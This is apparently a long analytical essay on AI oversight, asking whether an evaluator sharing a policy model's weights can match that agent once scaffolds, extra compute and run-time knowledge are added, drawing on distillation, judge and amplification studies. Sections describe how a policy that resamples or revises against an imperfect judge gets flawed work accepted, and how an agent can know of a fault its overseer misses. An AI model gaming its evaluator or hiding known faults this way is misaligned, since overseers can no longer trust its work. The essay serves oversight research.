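It makes sense to talk about the capability of weights because weights are what a developer copies to serve another customer, publishes in an open release, or loses to a thief. Whoever has the weights chooses the scaffold, tools and compute, so the developer's own configuration is a poor guide to how the model will be used. Even a perfect content filter does not help if someone else runs the weights without it.

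Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* makes a related distinction between a system's absolute capabilities, the full set of behaviours it could exhibit, and its available affordances, the resources and opportunities its environment gives it. Developers can limit affordances through guardrails, staged deployment and security, and Apollo Research recommends auditing any proposed change to a system's affordances. For a decision about releasing weights, the relevant quantity is attainable capability across all configurations an outsider could afford.

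Harding and Sharadin argue that identical test conditions can handicap one model more than another, so a fair comparison tests each model under the conditions in which it does best.

Weights also limit what any configuration can reach, but only if K is limited. Sunehag points out that if the permitted input is long enough to contain the answer, the system need only copy it out. ARC Prize's scaffold that replays human moves is a real example. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) studies a subtler case, in which a strong model builds a scaffold for a weaker model whose weights stay fixed. If K includes such scaffolds, some of the strong model's know-how counts towards the weak model's attainable capability. If K has no limits, a tool may call a better model, and every set of weights attains whatever that model can do.

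*From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) proposes removing the scaffold to see how much of the ability was the system's own. It compares two illustrative systems that both retrieve facts with 80% accuracy. One relies on facts cached in its context window and falls to 20% without them. The other searches stored documents and still reaches 65% with search off, so the paper counts its scaffold as a genuine extension of an ability. This is a sensible test for deciding how much credit the model deserves. But if a notes file makes an evaluator right 80% of the time, an overseer can use the evaluator while the file is there, even if the ability disappears without it.

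Attainable capability is also hard to measure. Barbaste and colleagues describe a "scaffold-capability frontier", roughly the least scaffolding a model needs to reach a given success rate. They say that measuring it would require a fixed distribution of tasks, a fixed model, a measure of scaffold complexity and a target rate. They offer no such measurement and call the frontier a hypothesis. Testers can try only some of the permitted configurations and may miss better ones, so their estimates of attainable capability will tend to be too low.

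For someone deciding whether to release weights, the cautious estimate of their capability is the most that anyone could get out of them. The employee at the clinic company needs to know the least that the evaluator will do in its forty seconds, which an upper limit doesn't show. But in the invented example, the upper limit does show that the company could catch 11 more of the 20 faults without training a better model, by giving the evaluator the agent's time, notes and test runner.

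## Can a scaffold's contribution be trained into the weights?

If the clinic company gave its evaluator all the agent's resources, every check might cost as much as the agent's own work. A defender of the parity argument may prefer a cheaper option, which is to train a copy of the model on thousands of records of the scaffolded agent's work until the copy can do the same work without a scaffold. Training changes the weights, so this evaluator would no longer satisfy step 1 of the argument. But it would still be the same size as the policy's model, and if the training worked, evaluation could still keep up with the agent.

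Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested whether a scaffold's contribution can be trained into the weights. A base model M and a scaffold A together form the teacher, written A[M]. Each run of the teacher leaves a trace, the full sequence of calls and answers. A student model of M's size learns to predict these traces token by token. It then has to match the teacher's accuracy in one continuous output, without the scaffold.

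### Brackets and boxes

Gai and colleagues began with two toy tasks, because they could train small models on them from scratch and control how unfamiliar the test cases were. In the bracket task, the model writes a string of 64 brackets of four kinds, in which every opening bracket must have a matching closing one in the right order. The unfamiliar test cases reverse how often each kind appears. In the puzzle Sokoban, a player pushes a box onto a target, here on a five-by-five grid with up to three walls. The unfamiliar cases tend to have longer solutions.

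They used a backtracking scaffold called VGB on both tasks. The model proposes a move, and a verifier estimates the chance that the model would finish correctly from there. If the move lowers that chance from V to V′, the scaffold takes it back with probability 1 − V′/V. For example, if a move cuts the chance from 0.8 to 0.2, the scaffold takes it back three times out of four. For Sokoban they also used A* search, which keeps a queue of board positions and always explores the one with the lowest sum of moves made and estimated distance left. Their version explores only the two moves to which the base model assigns the highest probability at each position.

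The A* teacher solved 99% of the familiar puzzles and 98% of the unfamiliar ones. Same-size students trained from scratch on its search traces did worse than the base model with no scaffold, probably because search traces are harder to learn than clean solutions. Students that started as the base model and trained on a mixture of traces and clean solutions did about as well as the base model but much worse than the teacher.

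Gai and colleagues then checked whether better training would help. They varied the share of clean solutions from 0% to 100%, the training length from 3,000 to 8,000 steps and the number of traces from 1,000 to 20,000. They also drew traces from unfamiliar puzzles, tried four trace formats and repeated the training with different random seeds. Clean solutions helped up to a share of about 30%, but they only brought the student back to the base model's level. Using 20 times as many traces made almost no difference. No same-size student matched its teacher in any setting.

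### Competition mathematics

The same gap appeared with Qwen3-1.7B, a pretrained language model with 1.7 billion weights. The scaffold, called Branching, arranges calls to the model in a tree. Each call at the bottom attempts the problem independently, and each call higher up reads the solutions below it and writes a new one. A tree with d branches at each point and L levels above the bottom has 1 + d + d² + … + d^L calls, so d = 4 and L = 3 gives 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 calls.

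On 500 competition problems, the model alone got about 31% right, and the same model in a scaffold that made 85 calls got 43.6%. Gai and colleagues flattened the scaffold's successful runs into single transcripts and trained the model to write a whole transcript in one call. When the scaffold used small trees of calls, the trained model recovered most of the scaffold's gain. With larger trees the scaffold kept improving, but the trained model levelled off near 36% and its accuracy collapsed at depth three. Letting the training adjust more of the model's weights added only 2.2 points, while training a 4-billion-parameter model instead closed the gap with the scaffold. The larger model would presumably be better at mathematics even without the transcripts, so some of its success may have little to do with absorbing the scaffold.

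Some traces are too long to learn from. Gai and colleagues also applied Branching to QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model for writing olympiad proofs. A tree of 40 calls gave a clear gain, but trees of up to seven calls did not. The 40-call traces ran to about 1.4 million tokens, and the model can read only 262,000 at once, so Gai and colleagues did not try to train a student.

### Why a student might be unable to learn the search

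Gai and colleagues suspect that the student cannot represent the teacher's computation, however well they train it. They prove a version of this for a problem about directed graphs, which consist of points (vertices) joined by one-way arrows (edges). The reachability problem is to determine whether some chain of arrows leads from a given start to a given target. Many practical questions have this form. For example, if each vertex is a state of the clinic's booking system and each arrow is an action by a receptionist, then whether two patients can ever end up in the same slot is a reachability question.

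The model in the proof only looks up whether there is an arrow from a given vertex u to a given vertex v. The scaffold uses these answers to run a breadth-first search. It records which vertices it has reached and which of them it reached in the last round (the frontier). In each round it queries the model on every pair of a frontier vertex and an unreached vertex, and it stops when a round reaches no new vertices.

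Take six vertices with the arrows 1→2, 1→3, 2→4, 3→5, 4→1 and 5→6, and ask whether 6 is reachable from 1.

| Round | Frontier | Questions to the model | Arrows found | Reached so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 1→2, 1→3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 6 | 2→4, 3→5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 4, 5 | 2 | 5→6 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |

After 13 questions the answer is yes. If the last arrow ran from 6 to 5 instead, the third round would find nothing, and the answer after 13 questions would be no. The model handles only one pair at a time, and the scaffold alone combines the results. On a graph with N vertices, the scaffold needs at most N² questions, and its record of the search takes about three bits per vertex.

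The student has to answer from the whole list of arrows, with nothing outside it to keep the record. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer does many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that depends on another's result has to happen in a later layer. Following a path of 1,000 arrows one at a time would therefore take about 1,000 layers. A network could instead repeatedly join short paths into paths twice as long, but it would still need about ten rounds, and more as the graph grows.

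Nobody has proved that no cleverer method can work with the same few layers for every graph, so the theorem has to assume it. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a class of circuits called TC⁰ can compute anything that a fixed-depth transformer of reasonable size can. These circuits have a fixed number of layers however long the input is, their size grows at most polynomially with input length, and their gates can check whether enough of their inputs are on. NL is the class of problems that a machine can solve with very little memory if it always guesses correctly. Reachability belongs to NL because such a machine only has to remember its current vertex and how many steps it has taken.

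Reachability is also one of the hardest problems in NL. Any NL problem becomes a reachability question if each possible state of the machine is a vertex and each legal step is an arrow, and a very shallow circuit can do this translation. So if a TC⁰ circuit could decide reachability on every graph, TC⁰ would contain all of NL. Complexity theorists widely believe that it doesn't, and if they are right, no fixed-depth student can do in general what the scaffold does with a trivial model.

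A short chain of thought (reasoning that the model writes before its answer) does not help the student. In the theorem, "short" means that its length grows only as the logarithm of the input's length. For example, if the input has 1,023 symbols and the student may write ten symbols of reasoning, each 0 or 1, there are only 1,024 possible pieces of reasoning. A circuit can include a checker for each, run them all in parallel and accept if any of them passes, which adds two layers. If the student could write 1,000 symbols, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possibilities, and a circuit built this way would be impossibly large.

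The theorem explains less about the experiments than Gai and colleagues suggest. It concerns graphs of every size, whereas a large enough network could in principle memorise the answer for every six-vertex graph. It also applies to any student of fixed depth and polynomial size, however many parameters it has, so it can't explain why a 4-billion-parameter student succeeded where a smaller one failed. It does not cover long reasoning, which current models routinely produce. The theorem does show that a student can fail to match a scaffold even when training is not at fault, and the failed training sweeps are consistent with that.

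### What closes the gap, and what this means for an evaluator

One way to narrow the gap between student and teacher was to use a larger student. On Sokoban with backtracking, the largest students overtook their teacher on both familiar and unfamiliar puzzles. With A* search, the gap shrank from 65 points to 13 as the students grew, but none of them reached the teacher. An evaluator that is larger than the policy's model may therefore not need the policy's scaffold. But a developer whose policy already runs on its largest model has no larger model to use as the evaluator.

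Training a student on a simpler scaffold also helped, though the evidence is thin. Gai and colleagues replaced VGB with a rule that deletes the last four tokens whenever a verifier flags a mistake. On familiar brackets the student reached 97.0%, close to the 99.6% of a teacher with a perfect verifier, but the base model already scored 94.7%, so there was little to learn. On unfamiliar brackets the teacher scored 87.3%, the best student 68.0% and the base model 65.0%. The small Branching trees are better evidence, because the student recovered most of a real gain there. So an evaluator of the policy's size might learn what a simple scaffold adds, but developers usually build elaborate ones because they expect the extra calls to improve results.

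The remaining option is for the model to reason for longer. Gai and colleagues gave a small transformer arithmetic problems that took 20 steps to solve and trained it to write out only the first part of the solution before answering. With a scaffold that sampled 16 candidates for each step and kept a correct one, accuracy was high however few steps the model had learned to write. Without the scaffold, accuracy jumped to the same level when the model wrote 19 of the 20 steps. The comparison favours the scaffold, since its verifier had access to the correct next step, but it still shows that a model can replace a scaffold by writing out almost the whole computation.

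Longer reasoning is the only one of these remedies that doesn't require changing the evaluator copy's weights. If the company lets the fresh session reason for long enough, it may be able to work through the clock-change case without the agent's scaffold, but the extra inference compute would offset the savings from leaving out the scaffold.

### A case where training did work

Ye, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Zero*, had more success with Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters. They built a specialised scaffold for each of three kinds of work: editing spreadsheets, operating simulated apps and working out which chemicals could produce a given molecule. They then trained the model to do without these scaffolds, though it still ran in a plain one with a single command-line tool.

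| Task | Untrained, plain scaffold | Untrained, specialised scaffold | Trained, plain scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheets | 31.0% | 39.0% | 44.0% |
| Simulated apps | 26.8% | 48.2% | 58.9% |
| Chemistry | 12.0% | 38.0% | 30.0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 41.7% | 44.3% |

Each row is a single run on at most 100 tasks or scenarios, so the trained model's 2.6-point lead over the specialised scaffold could be chance. Its 21-point gain over the untrained model is much too large to be chance. The trained model also used far fewer tokens than the untrained model did with the specialised scaffold.

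But training the student model directly on traces from runs with the specialised scaffold, as the defender of parity proposes, didn't work when Ye and colleagues tried it in the chemistry task. When the traces came from the student's own runs, its score stayed at 12%. When they came from GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, its score fell to 3%, because it kept trying to call tools that the plain scaffold didn't have. In the method that worked, Sol read each step the student proposed before the student carried it out, and changed it as little as possible to fit the specialised scaffold's guidance, using only actions available to the student. When Sol made corrections without that guidance, the student reached only 11%, and when Sol was given the correct answers instead, the student reached 15%.

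Training transferred the scaffold's habits into the weights better than its knowledge. The trained model reloaded a saved workbook to check it in all 17 cases where the untrained model had done so only with the specialised scaffold. In chemistry, where the specialised scaffold also contained facts about reactions and code for checking molecules, the trained model stayed eight points behind. *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation* (2026) likewise found that an image generator kept part of a scaffold's benefit in its weights after training.

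Gai and colleagues' results are compatible with Ye and colleagues' because their students faced different tests. Gai and colleagues' students had to produce the entire search in one output. Qwen3.5-9B could still run code and use the results to decide what to do next, so it had to learn which steps to take but did not have to do every computation itself. An evaluator trained like Qwen3.5-9B would still need some scaffold. It would also need a capable reviewer during training, because Ye and colleagues found that weaker reviewers can do harm. If the policy is the strongest model available, the only reviewer of that strength may be another copy of it.

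### Moving the scaffold instead

A developer can also copy the scaffold without changing the weights. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies methods of passing ability between agents by whether the ability ends up in a model's weights, in reusable files such as notes and tools, or in the scaffold's control logic. Files and control logic work with any model that can use them.

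In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (August 2026), strong models built scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini on four tests of reasoning about what other people believe and want. The builders saw 5% of the questions, with answers. GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy rose from 48.8% to 76.3% over all runs, and to 91.2% with the best scaffold. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9% without a scaffold.

Much of that ability went into the code around the weak model. In the best run, code or fixed rules answered 86% of the questions, and in another run they answered all of them. Across runs, scaffolds that left less to the model generally scored higher (correlation 0.72). Scaffolds helped a stronger target less. Gemini 3.5 Flash already scored 76.1% alone, and scaffolds made it worse in 9 of 20 combinations of builder and test. GPT-5.4-mini also improved by 17 to 22 points with scaffolds it built for itself, though stronger builders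 did better on average. An evaluator copy might therefore be able to build some of its own support.

A scaffold can also help models it wasn't designed for. *StarHarness* (2026) applied a scaffold developed with GPT-5.4, unchanged, to other GPT and Qwen models on three sets of business tasks, and all the models improved. On one set, Qwen3.5-27B rose from 25.6% to 70.0%, above the 50.8% that GPT-5.5 scored without the scaffold. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports an average gain of about 10 points when six other models used a scaffold built with GPT-5.3-Codex.

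Other gains were much smaller. A scaffold from *HarnessCompass* (2026), also developed with GPT-5.4, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 70.0% to 73.8%. In *Harness^2* (2026), a scaffold refined for Gemini 3.5 Flash added only 2.6 points on coding and 1.1 on office work for Claude Opus 4.8. In *ExpHarness* (2026), a scaffold moved from a large model to a smaller one did worse than a scaffold trained for the smaller model. An evaluator that runs on the policy's own weights avoids this mismatch.

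Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Elicitation or Expansion?* whether a better scaffold lets a model solve new problems or only solve the same ones more often. They ran each system up to 64 or 128 times per problem and counted the problems it solved at least once. On a test of legal reasoning, a 20-billion-parameter model with an optimised scaffold beat a 120-billion-parameter model with a basic one by 16 points on the first attempt. After 64 attempts, the smaller model had solved 56% of the cases and the larger one 60%. Most of the scaffold's benefit came from cases that the smaller model could already solve occasionally.

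Optimising the scaffold made some problems solvable. One question asked who produced the film *Blow Out*. With the basic scaffold, an 8-billion-parameter model repeated the question as its second search query and never found the right article in 128 attempts. The optimised scaffold had it search for the name it had just found, and it answered correctly 122 times. But on the questions labelled hard, no optimised scaffold let the 8-billion-parameter model overtake a 32-billion-parameter one. The difference was only a handful of questions, though it held at every number of attempts.

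A scaffold can also carry assumptions from its old task into a new one. Kim and colleagues developed the optimised scaffold partly on legal cases, then used it to sort customers' messages to a bank. Legal cases can involve several charges, so one of its prompt templates allowed several labels per case. The scaffold selected this template for the bank's messages too, although each needed exactly one label, and the share it had solved after 64 attempts was 11 percentage points lower than the basic scaffold's. The clinic company could have a similar problem if it gave its evaluator the agent's scaffold unchanged, since its developers tuned that scaffold for writing booking systems and may never have tested it on finding faults in them.

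## How much inference compute does the evaluator need?

Inference compute is the easiest part of a configuration to change. The clinic company could give its evaluator more by raising a setting and paying a larger bill. How much the evaluator needs depends on how much compute the policy uses, and on whether the policy's extra attempts go into finding good work or, in effect, work that the evaluator will accept.

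### What repeated attempts buy

Suppose a policy has a 1% chance of solving a task on each attempt, its scaffold can recognise a correct solution, and the attempts are independent. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a policy solves a task on 1% of independent attempts, its chance of solving it at least once is 9.6% with 10 attempts, 63% with 100 and 99.3% with 500. An evaluator with the same weights that makes one attempt at the task, for example to compare its own answer with the policy's, succeeds 1% of the time.

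The scaffold's ability to recognise success matters as much as the number of attempts. Without it, the policy would finish with 500 answers, about five of them correct, and would be unable to tell which ones were correct.

Independence is a strong assumption. An average success rate of 1% could also mean that the policy always solves one task in a hundred and never solves the others, in which case 500 attempts solve no more tasks than one attempt. Or the policy might solve a tenth of the tasks 10% of the time and never solve the rest, in which case 500 attempts at each task would solve about 10% of the tasks.

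Real agents fall between these cases. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.5 five times on each task of Terminal-Bench 2. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time, and at least one of the five succeeded on 92.1% of tasks. If the attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, at least one would have succeeded on more than 99.9% of tasks. The failures must therefore cluster on tasks that GPT-5.5 rarely or never solves in that scaffold. Even so, the four extra attempts more than halved the share of unsolved tasks.

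### The same network with and without search

A clear example of fixed weights run with different amounts of compute is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained in 2017 entirely on games against itself. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The full program adds a tree search, which follows promising moves several steps ahead, uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions, and chooses a move based on the results.

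DeepMind rated the network with and without search on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The raw network, playing its most probable move, scored 3,055, and the same network with five seconds of search per move scored 5,185. The version of AlphaGo that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 scored 3,739, so search moved the same weights from well below that program to far above it. Taken literally, the 2,130-point gap means the raw network would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search, though nobody can measure such a one-sided match directly.

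DeepMind also trained the network to predict the moves that the search chose, then searched again with the improved network, repeating this over 29 million games. The network became much stronger, but search still improved its play at the end of training. An evaluator with only the raw network would disagree with the full program mostly on moves where the search had overruled the network's first choice, and the evaluator is least likely to be right about those moves.

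Language models also gain from extra compute, but much less predictably. More reasoning effort helped GPT-6 Astra a great deal on ARC-AGI-3 under one scaffold and hardly at all under the other. A likely reason for the difference from Go is that AlphaGo Zero's search uses the exact rules of the game, so it can compute the result of any move. A model that writes a proof or a booking system usually has no such simulator, so its search is only as good as the method used to check which attempts worked.

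### When the policy searches against the judge

Often the thing that tells the policy whether an attempt has worked is the evaluator itself. Suppose the evaluator wrongly accepts 2% of flawed answers, and a policy keeps submitting flawed answers to one task until it has tried 100. If the evaluator's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one answer gets through is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

To hold the overall rate at 2%, the company needs a per-answer error rate f that satisfies 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰⁰ = 0.02, which gives f ≈ 0.02%. The rule of thumb is to divide the tolerable overall rate by the number of attempts, so an evaluator that was good enough for a policy with one attempt must make about a hundredth as many mistakes per answer when the policy gets a hundred attempts.

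Here too the mistakes may not be independent. If the evaluator errs on 2% of tasks whatever the answer says, and never errs on the rest, 100 attempts are no more likely than one to get a wrong answer past it. Even without independence, the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error, so an error rate of 0.02% on each of 100 answers guarantees at most a 2% chance of any error.

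That guarantee covers only answers similar to those used to measure the error rate. A policy that reads the reasons for each rejection and revises its answer may soon produce flawed answers that the evaluator accepts far more than 2% of the time, and then even 87% is too low. Training on the evaluator's verdicts has a similar effect, even if the policy never revises its answers.

If a policy succeeds on 1% of attempts and the evaluator accepts every correct answer and 2% of flawed ones, each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a correct answer that passes and a 0.99 × 2% = 1.98% chance of producing a flawed answer that passes. The first answer to pass is therefore flawed with probability 1.98/2.98, or about 66%, and allowing more attempts does not reduce this probability. With the same evaluator and a policy that succeeds on 40% of attempts, the first answer to pass is flawed only about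 3% of the time. An evaluator that is adequate for tasks the policy often gets right can therefore be nearly useless for tasks the policy rarely gets right.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in real programs. They had models write many solutions to short programming tasks, accepted those that passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, and then ran a much larger set of hidden tests on the accepted solutions. One accepted solution was supposed to return only the positive numbers in a list. It converted decimals to whole numbers first, but the ordinary tests did not reveal this error because they contained only whole numbers.

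Weaker models produced more of these false positives. The weakest models' accepted solutions were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so no number of attempts would have let them match GPT-4o. When Stroebl and colleagues set the penalty for a false positive at four times the benefit of a correct solution, the best policy for all four models in the comparison was to stop after at most five attempts, even with free compute.

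The models' false positive rate rose with the number of attempts, even though each attempt was a fresh sample, because most tasks were either easy or hard. The models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so the later attempts all went to hard tasks, where a passing solution was more likely to be wrong. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports something similar in mathematics. Automatic checking gave higher accuracy than checking by hand, the gap did not close as the number of attempts grew, and false positives were more common on harder benchmarks.

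The models in these two studies are old, and Stroebl and colleagues used human-written tests as the judge, not a model. But the arithmetic does not depend on either fact, and they point out that resampling against any judge that sometimes accepts wrong answers has the same kind of ceiling.

### An overseer with more compute by design

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) introduced iterated amplification, an oversight proposal that gives the overseer more compute than the policy from the start. The overseer is a human, H, who breaks a question into subquestions, sends each to a copy of the current agent, X, and combines the answers. A second model learns to imitate H's part so that H doesn't have to handle every question. X learns to predict the combined system's answer directly, and as X improves, the combined system improves too.

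One of their test tasks is to find which position an item reaches after k repetitions of a fixed shuffle of 64 items. H can look up the result of a single shuffle. Suppose X has learned to answer for up to eight shuffles. To find the result of sixteen, H asks one copy of X where the item is after eight, then asks another where an item starting there will be after eight more. No single copy could have answered the original question. X then trains on the answers for sixteen shuffles until it can give them in one step, and H can move on to thirty-two.

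All the copies have the same weights as the agent in training. The method's key assumption is that a human can coordinate several copies so that they do better than one, so it doesn't require a single copy to match another. The collaboration may be very inefficient. Christiano and colleagues say that ten agents working together still provide a useful training signal if they do 10% better than one. The copies also don't need to work at the same time, which matters for tasks that are hard to split up.

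So the parity argument misdescribes this proposal if it assumes that the overseer is only equal to the policy. The overseer is supposed to be a little stronger, and whether it is depends on how well people can break real tasks into parts. The experiments covered five artificial tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human, and Christiano and colleagues say the results shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

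A scaffold around the policy makes it harder for the human overseer to keep an advantage in compute. In the experiments, X answered each question in a single run of one network, so an overseer with a few copies of X had more compute than X alone. If a developer puts X inside a scaffold that calls it thousands of times, an overseer with ten single calls to X has far less compute than the policy. The overseer regains the advantage by using copies of the whole scaffolded agent. For the clinic company, ten such copies could mean forty hours of agent time to judge four hours of work.

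### Whether developers can afford it

A developer could fairly object that this is too expensive to be competitive. A rival that trains on a cheap signal, such as automated tests or quick ratings, gets more training for the same money, and a safer method that produces weaker systems may find no users. The extra compute may also change what the agent learns. If the overseer uses ten times as much compute as the agent, the agent can try fewer actions during training, and it may have to spend some of its capacity predicting what the overseer would approve of.

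One way to reduce the compute is to consult the overseer less often. Suppose one run of the policy uses 1 unit of compute and one judgement uses 10. The average compute per run is then 11 units if the overseer judges every run, 2 if it judges one run in ten, and 1.1 if it judges one in a hundred. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning aims to train well on such sparse judgements, for example by using a reward model to predict the missing ones. With a reward model, however, the policy spends most of its training searching for outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the calculations about false acceptances apply to the reward model.

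Reusing the overseer's answers can also reduce the compute needed. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the combined system made between 3 and 10 calls to X, the model being trained, and to the imitation of the human H for each answer. But X trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as training on them. The total per question was about twice that of ordinary training on known answers, which is a modest increase, although the tasks were toy ones.

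Amplification also needs the compute-heavy overseer only while X is training, and X works alone afterwards. This is a good defense of amplification as a training method, but it doesn't help a company whose evaluator checks finished work, because every check uses that compute. Even a tenfold slowdown might be better than giving up reinforcement learning, if reinforcement learning turns out to work much better than the other training methods.

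*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (2025) points out that compute used for verification could instead generate more candidate solutions. It compares verifiers that write out their reasoning with verifiers that only return a score, counting the compute used for both generation and checking. A developer who wants the best answer from a fixed compute budget may well do better with a quick verifier and more candidates. An overseer who wants to catch flawed work should be warier of that trade, because each additional candidate is another chance for a flawed one to get past a less careful judge.

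### What extra compute buys a judge

Several studies keep a judge's weights fixed and vary only how long it reasons or how often it reads the work. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), the judge marks individual steps of solutions to difficult mathematics problems as correct or incorrect. Kwok and colleagues show the judge two runs of a coding agent, one successful and one failed, and count how often it scores the successful one higher. Grayzel's *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) measures how often a judge with a reference solution agrees with human graders on whether an olympiad proof passes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the judge looks for omissions in AI-written clinical notes.

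| Study | Judge | Change in compute | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hard2Verify* | gpt-oss-120B | Low to high reasoning | 61.5 to 74.6 |
| Kwok and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 to 16 readings | 74.7% to 77.5% |
| Grayzel | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Default to high reasoning, at four times the cost | 84.0% to 84.0% |
| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Judge with a plain prompt | No reasoning to some | Up 0.101 |
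| *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* | Judge with a carefully engineered prompt | No reasoning to some | Up 0.013, within chance |

The scores are on different scales, so only changes within a row can be compared. The largest gain came from letting the judge think for longer before giving a single verdict. *Hard2Verify* also tried sampling several verdicts in parallel, but this brought no substantive gain. The paper explains that a judge has to go through a solution one step at a time, so several rushed readings can't replace a careful one.

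Kwok and colleagues found that repeating the judge's readings helped, but only up to a point. They explain that averaging K independent readings reduces the random part of the judge's error in proportion to 1/K but does not reduce consistent bias. On the harder comparisons, the readings tended to be wrong in the same way, so most of the benefit came from the first few readings.

Much of the improvement Kwok and colleagues found came from using each reading better, which takes little extra compute. An ordinary AI judge picks one score from a short scale, and on this benchmark it gave both runs in a pair the same score 27% of the time. Kwok and colleagues instead averaged all the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it. In one pair of runs, an agent had to speed up a database query without changing its results, and one run never properly checked that the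 results were the same. Over 100 readings, the ordinary judge tied the two runs 88 times and preferred the right one 12 times. The averaged score, on a 20-point scale, favored the right one 77 times. A single reading with this method was about as accurate as 16 readings by the ordinary judge.

The clinical-notes result suggests that instructions and compute can partly replace each other. Reasoning clearly improved a judge with a plain prompt, but the engineered prompt already gave most of that improvement without reasoning. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also describes a problem with tuning a judge's prompt automatically. The prompt search ran with reasoning switched off, so it could propose an instruction that the judge couldn't follow without reasoning, then give that instruction a low score.

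Extra reasoning can also make a judge worse. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested small Qwen3 models as judges, with and without reasoning, on three benchmarks where the judge picks the better of two responses. Reasoning helped most in mathematics and coding, where a judge has to check intermediate steps. On safety and general knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy because the judge brought in irrelevant considerations. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small program to decide, case by case and within a budget, when the judge should reason. The clinic's booking system is code, so more reasoning should help when judging it.

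The relationship between price and quality is less consistent when the judges are different models. Grayzel found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with human graders as often as Claude Opus 4.7 did, within chance, at about a hundredth of the cost. He attributes this largely to the reference solution, which leaves the judge less to work out, and notes that a similar study without references found cheap judges about 10% behind. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five models as live supervisors of other agents, scoring each by the damage its interventions prevented, minus a penalty for interrupting. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, shared the lead. They also reasoned the most, writing about 5,900 and 8,700 tokens at each check, against about 1,000 for GPT-6.1 Sol at its maximum effort. The supervisors also had different weights, so the comparison can't show that reasoning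 made the difference.

Even well-resourced judges capture only part of the gain available from a policy's multiple attempts. Kwok and colleagues' method chose among GPT-5.5's five attempts at each Terminal-Bench task and reached 86.5%. A single attempt reached 83.1% and perfect choices would have reached 92.1%, so the method captured a bit more than a third of the available gain. On SWE-bench Verified, with three attempts from three different models, it captured about a quarter. The method's judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was weaker than GPT-5.5, so an evaluator with the policy's weights might do better.

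Current error rates are even further from what would be needed against a policy that searches. Grayzel's strictest arrangement passes a proof only if three cheap judges all pass it. His figures imply that, on his full set of 1,000 proofs, it accepted about 45 of the 659 that human graders had failed, or 7%. If its mistakes were independent, a policy with ten flawed proofs of the same theorem would have about an even chance of getting at least one accepted. To keep that chance at 2%, the three judges together could accept only about 0.2% of flawed proofs, roughly a thirtieth of the rate they achieved when given the correct solution.

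## Which run-time knowledge and tools does the evaluator need?

Extra compute helps an evaluator less when it lacks something the policy found or made during the run. Paul Christiano described this difficulty in 2016 as the informed oversight problem. If an overseer and an agent had the same knowledge and abilities, their estimates of an action's value would agree, and the overseer's rating would make a good reward. But while choosing the action, the agent may find a fact or an argument that the overseer never finds, even if the overseer is smarter.

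Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that covered AI alignment, puts the problem more formally. An agent A produces an action y, and a smarter overseer B gives it the reward B(y). What people care about is the action's real value, U(y). Training on the reward works as intended if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which means that A can't predict B's mistakes. If E_A stands for what A expects given everything it knows, the condition is

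E_A[U(y)] = B(y) for every action y that A might take

Suppose A can deliver either of two booking systems, which B rates 6 and 8. While testing the second one, A found a fault that makes it worth only 4. The condition fails for the second system, and training on B's ratings pushes A to deliver it anyway.

### The erased Sudoku and the one-way function

Arbital's first example is a Sudoku in which A has to hand over part of a correct solution. A small version uses an empty 4-by-4 grid, where each row, column and 2-by-2 corner block must contain the numbers 1 to 4. A fills in the whole grid with the rows 1234, 3412, 4123 and 2341, then hands over only the 1, 2 and 3 at the start of the top row and the 4 in the third cell of the bottom row. If that 4 were in the last cell of the third row instead, the four numbers would still break no rule, but nobody could finish the grid, because the last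 cell of the top row would need a 4 and its column would already have one.

Anyone can check whether a partly filled 4-by-4 Sudoku can be finished, but on very large grids the problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. B can solve the puzzle itself, but if the puzzle has a huge number of solutions, most of them won't contain A's cells. A newspaper Sudoku has only one solution, so B could solve it and compare. A avoided the hard problem by filling the grid first and erasing cells afterwards.

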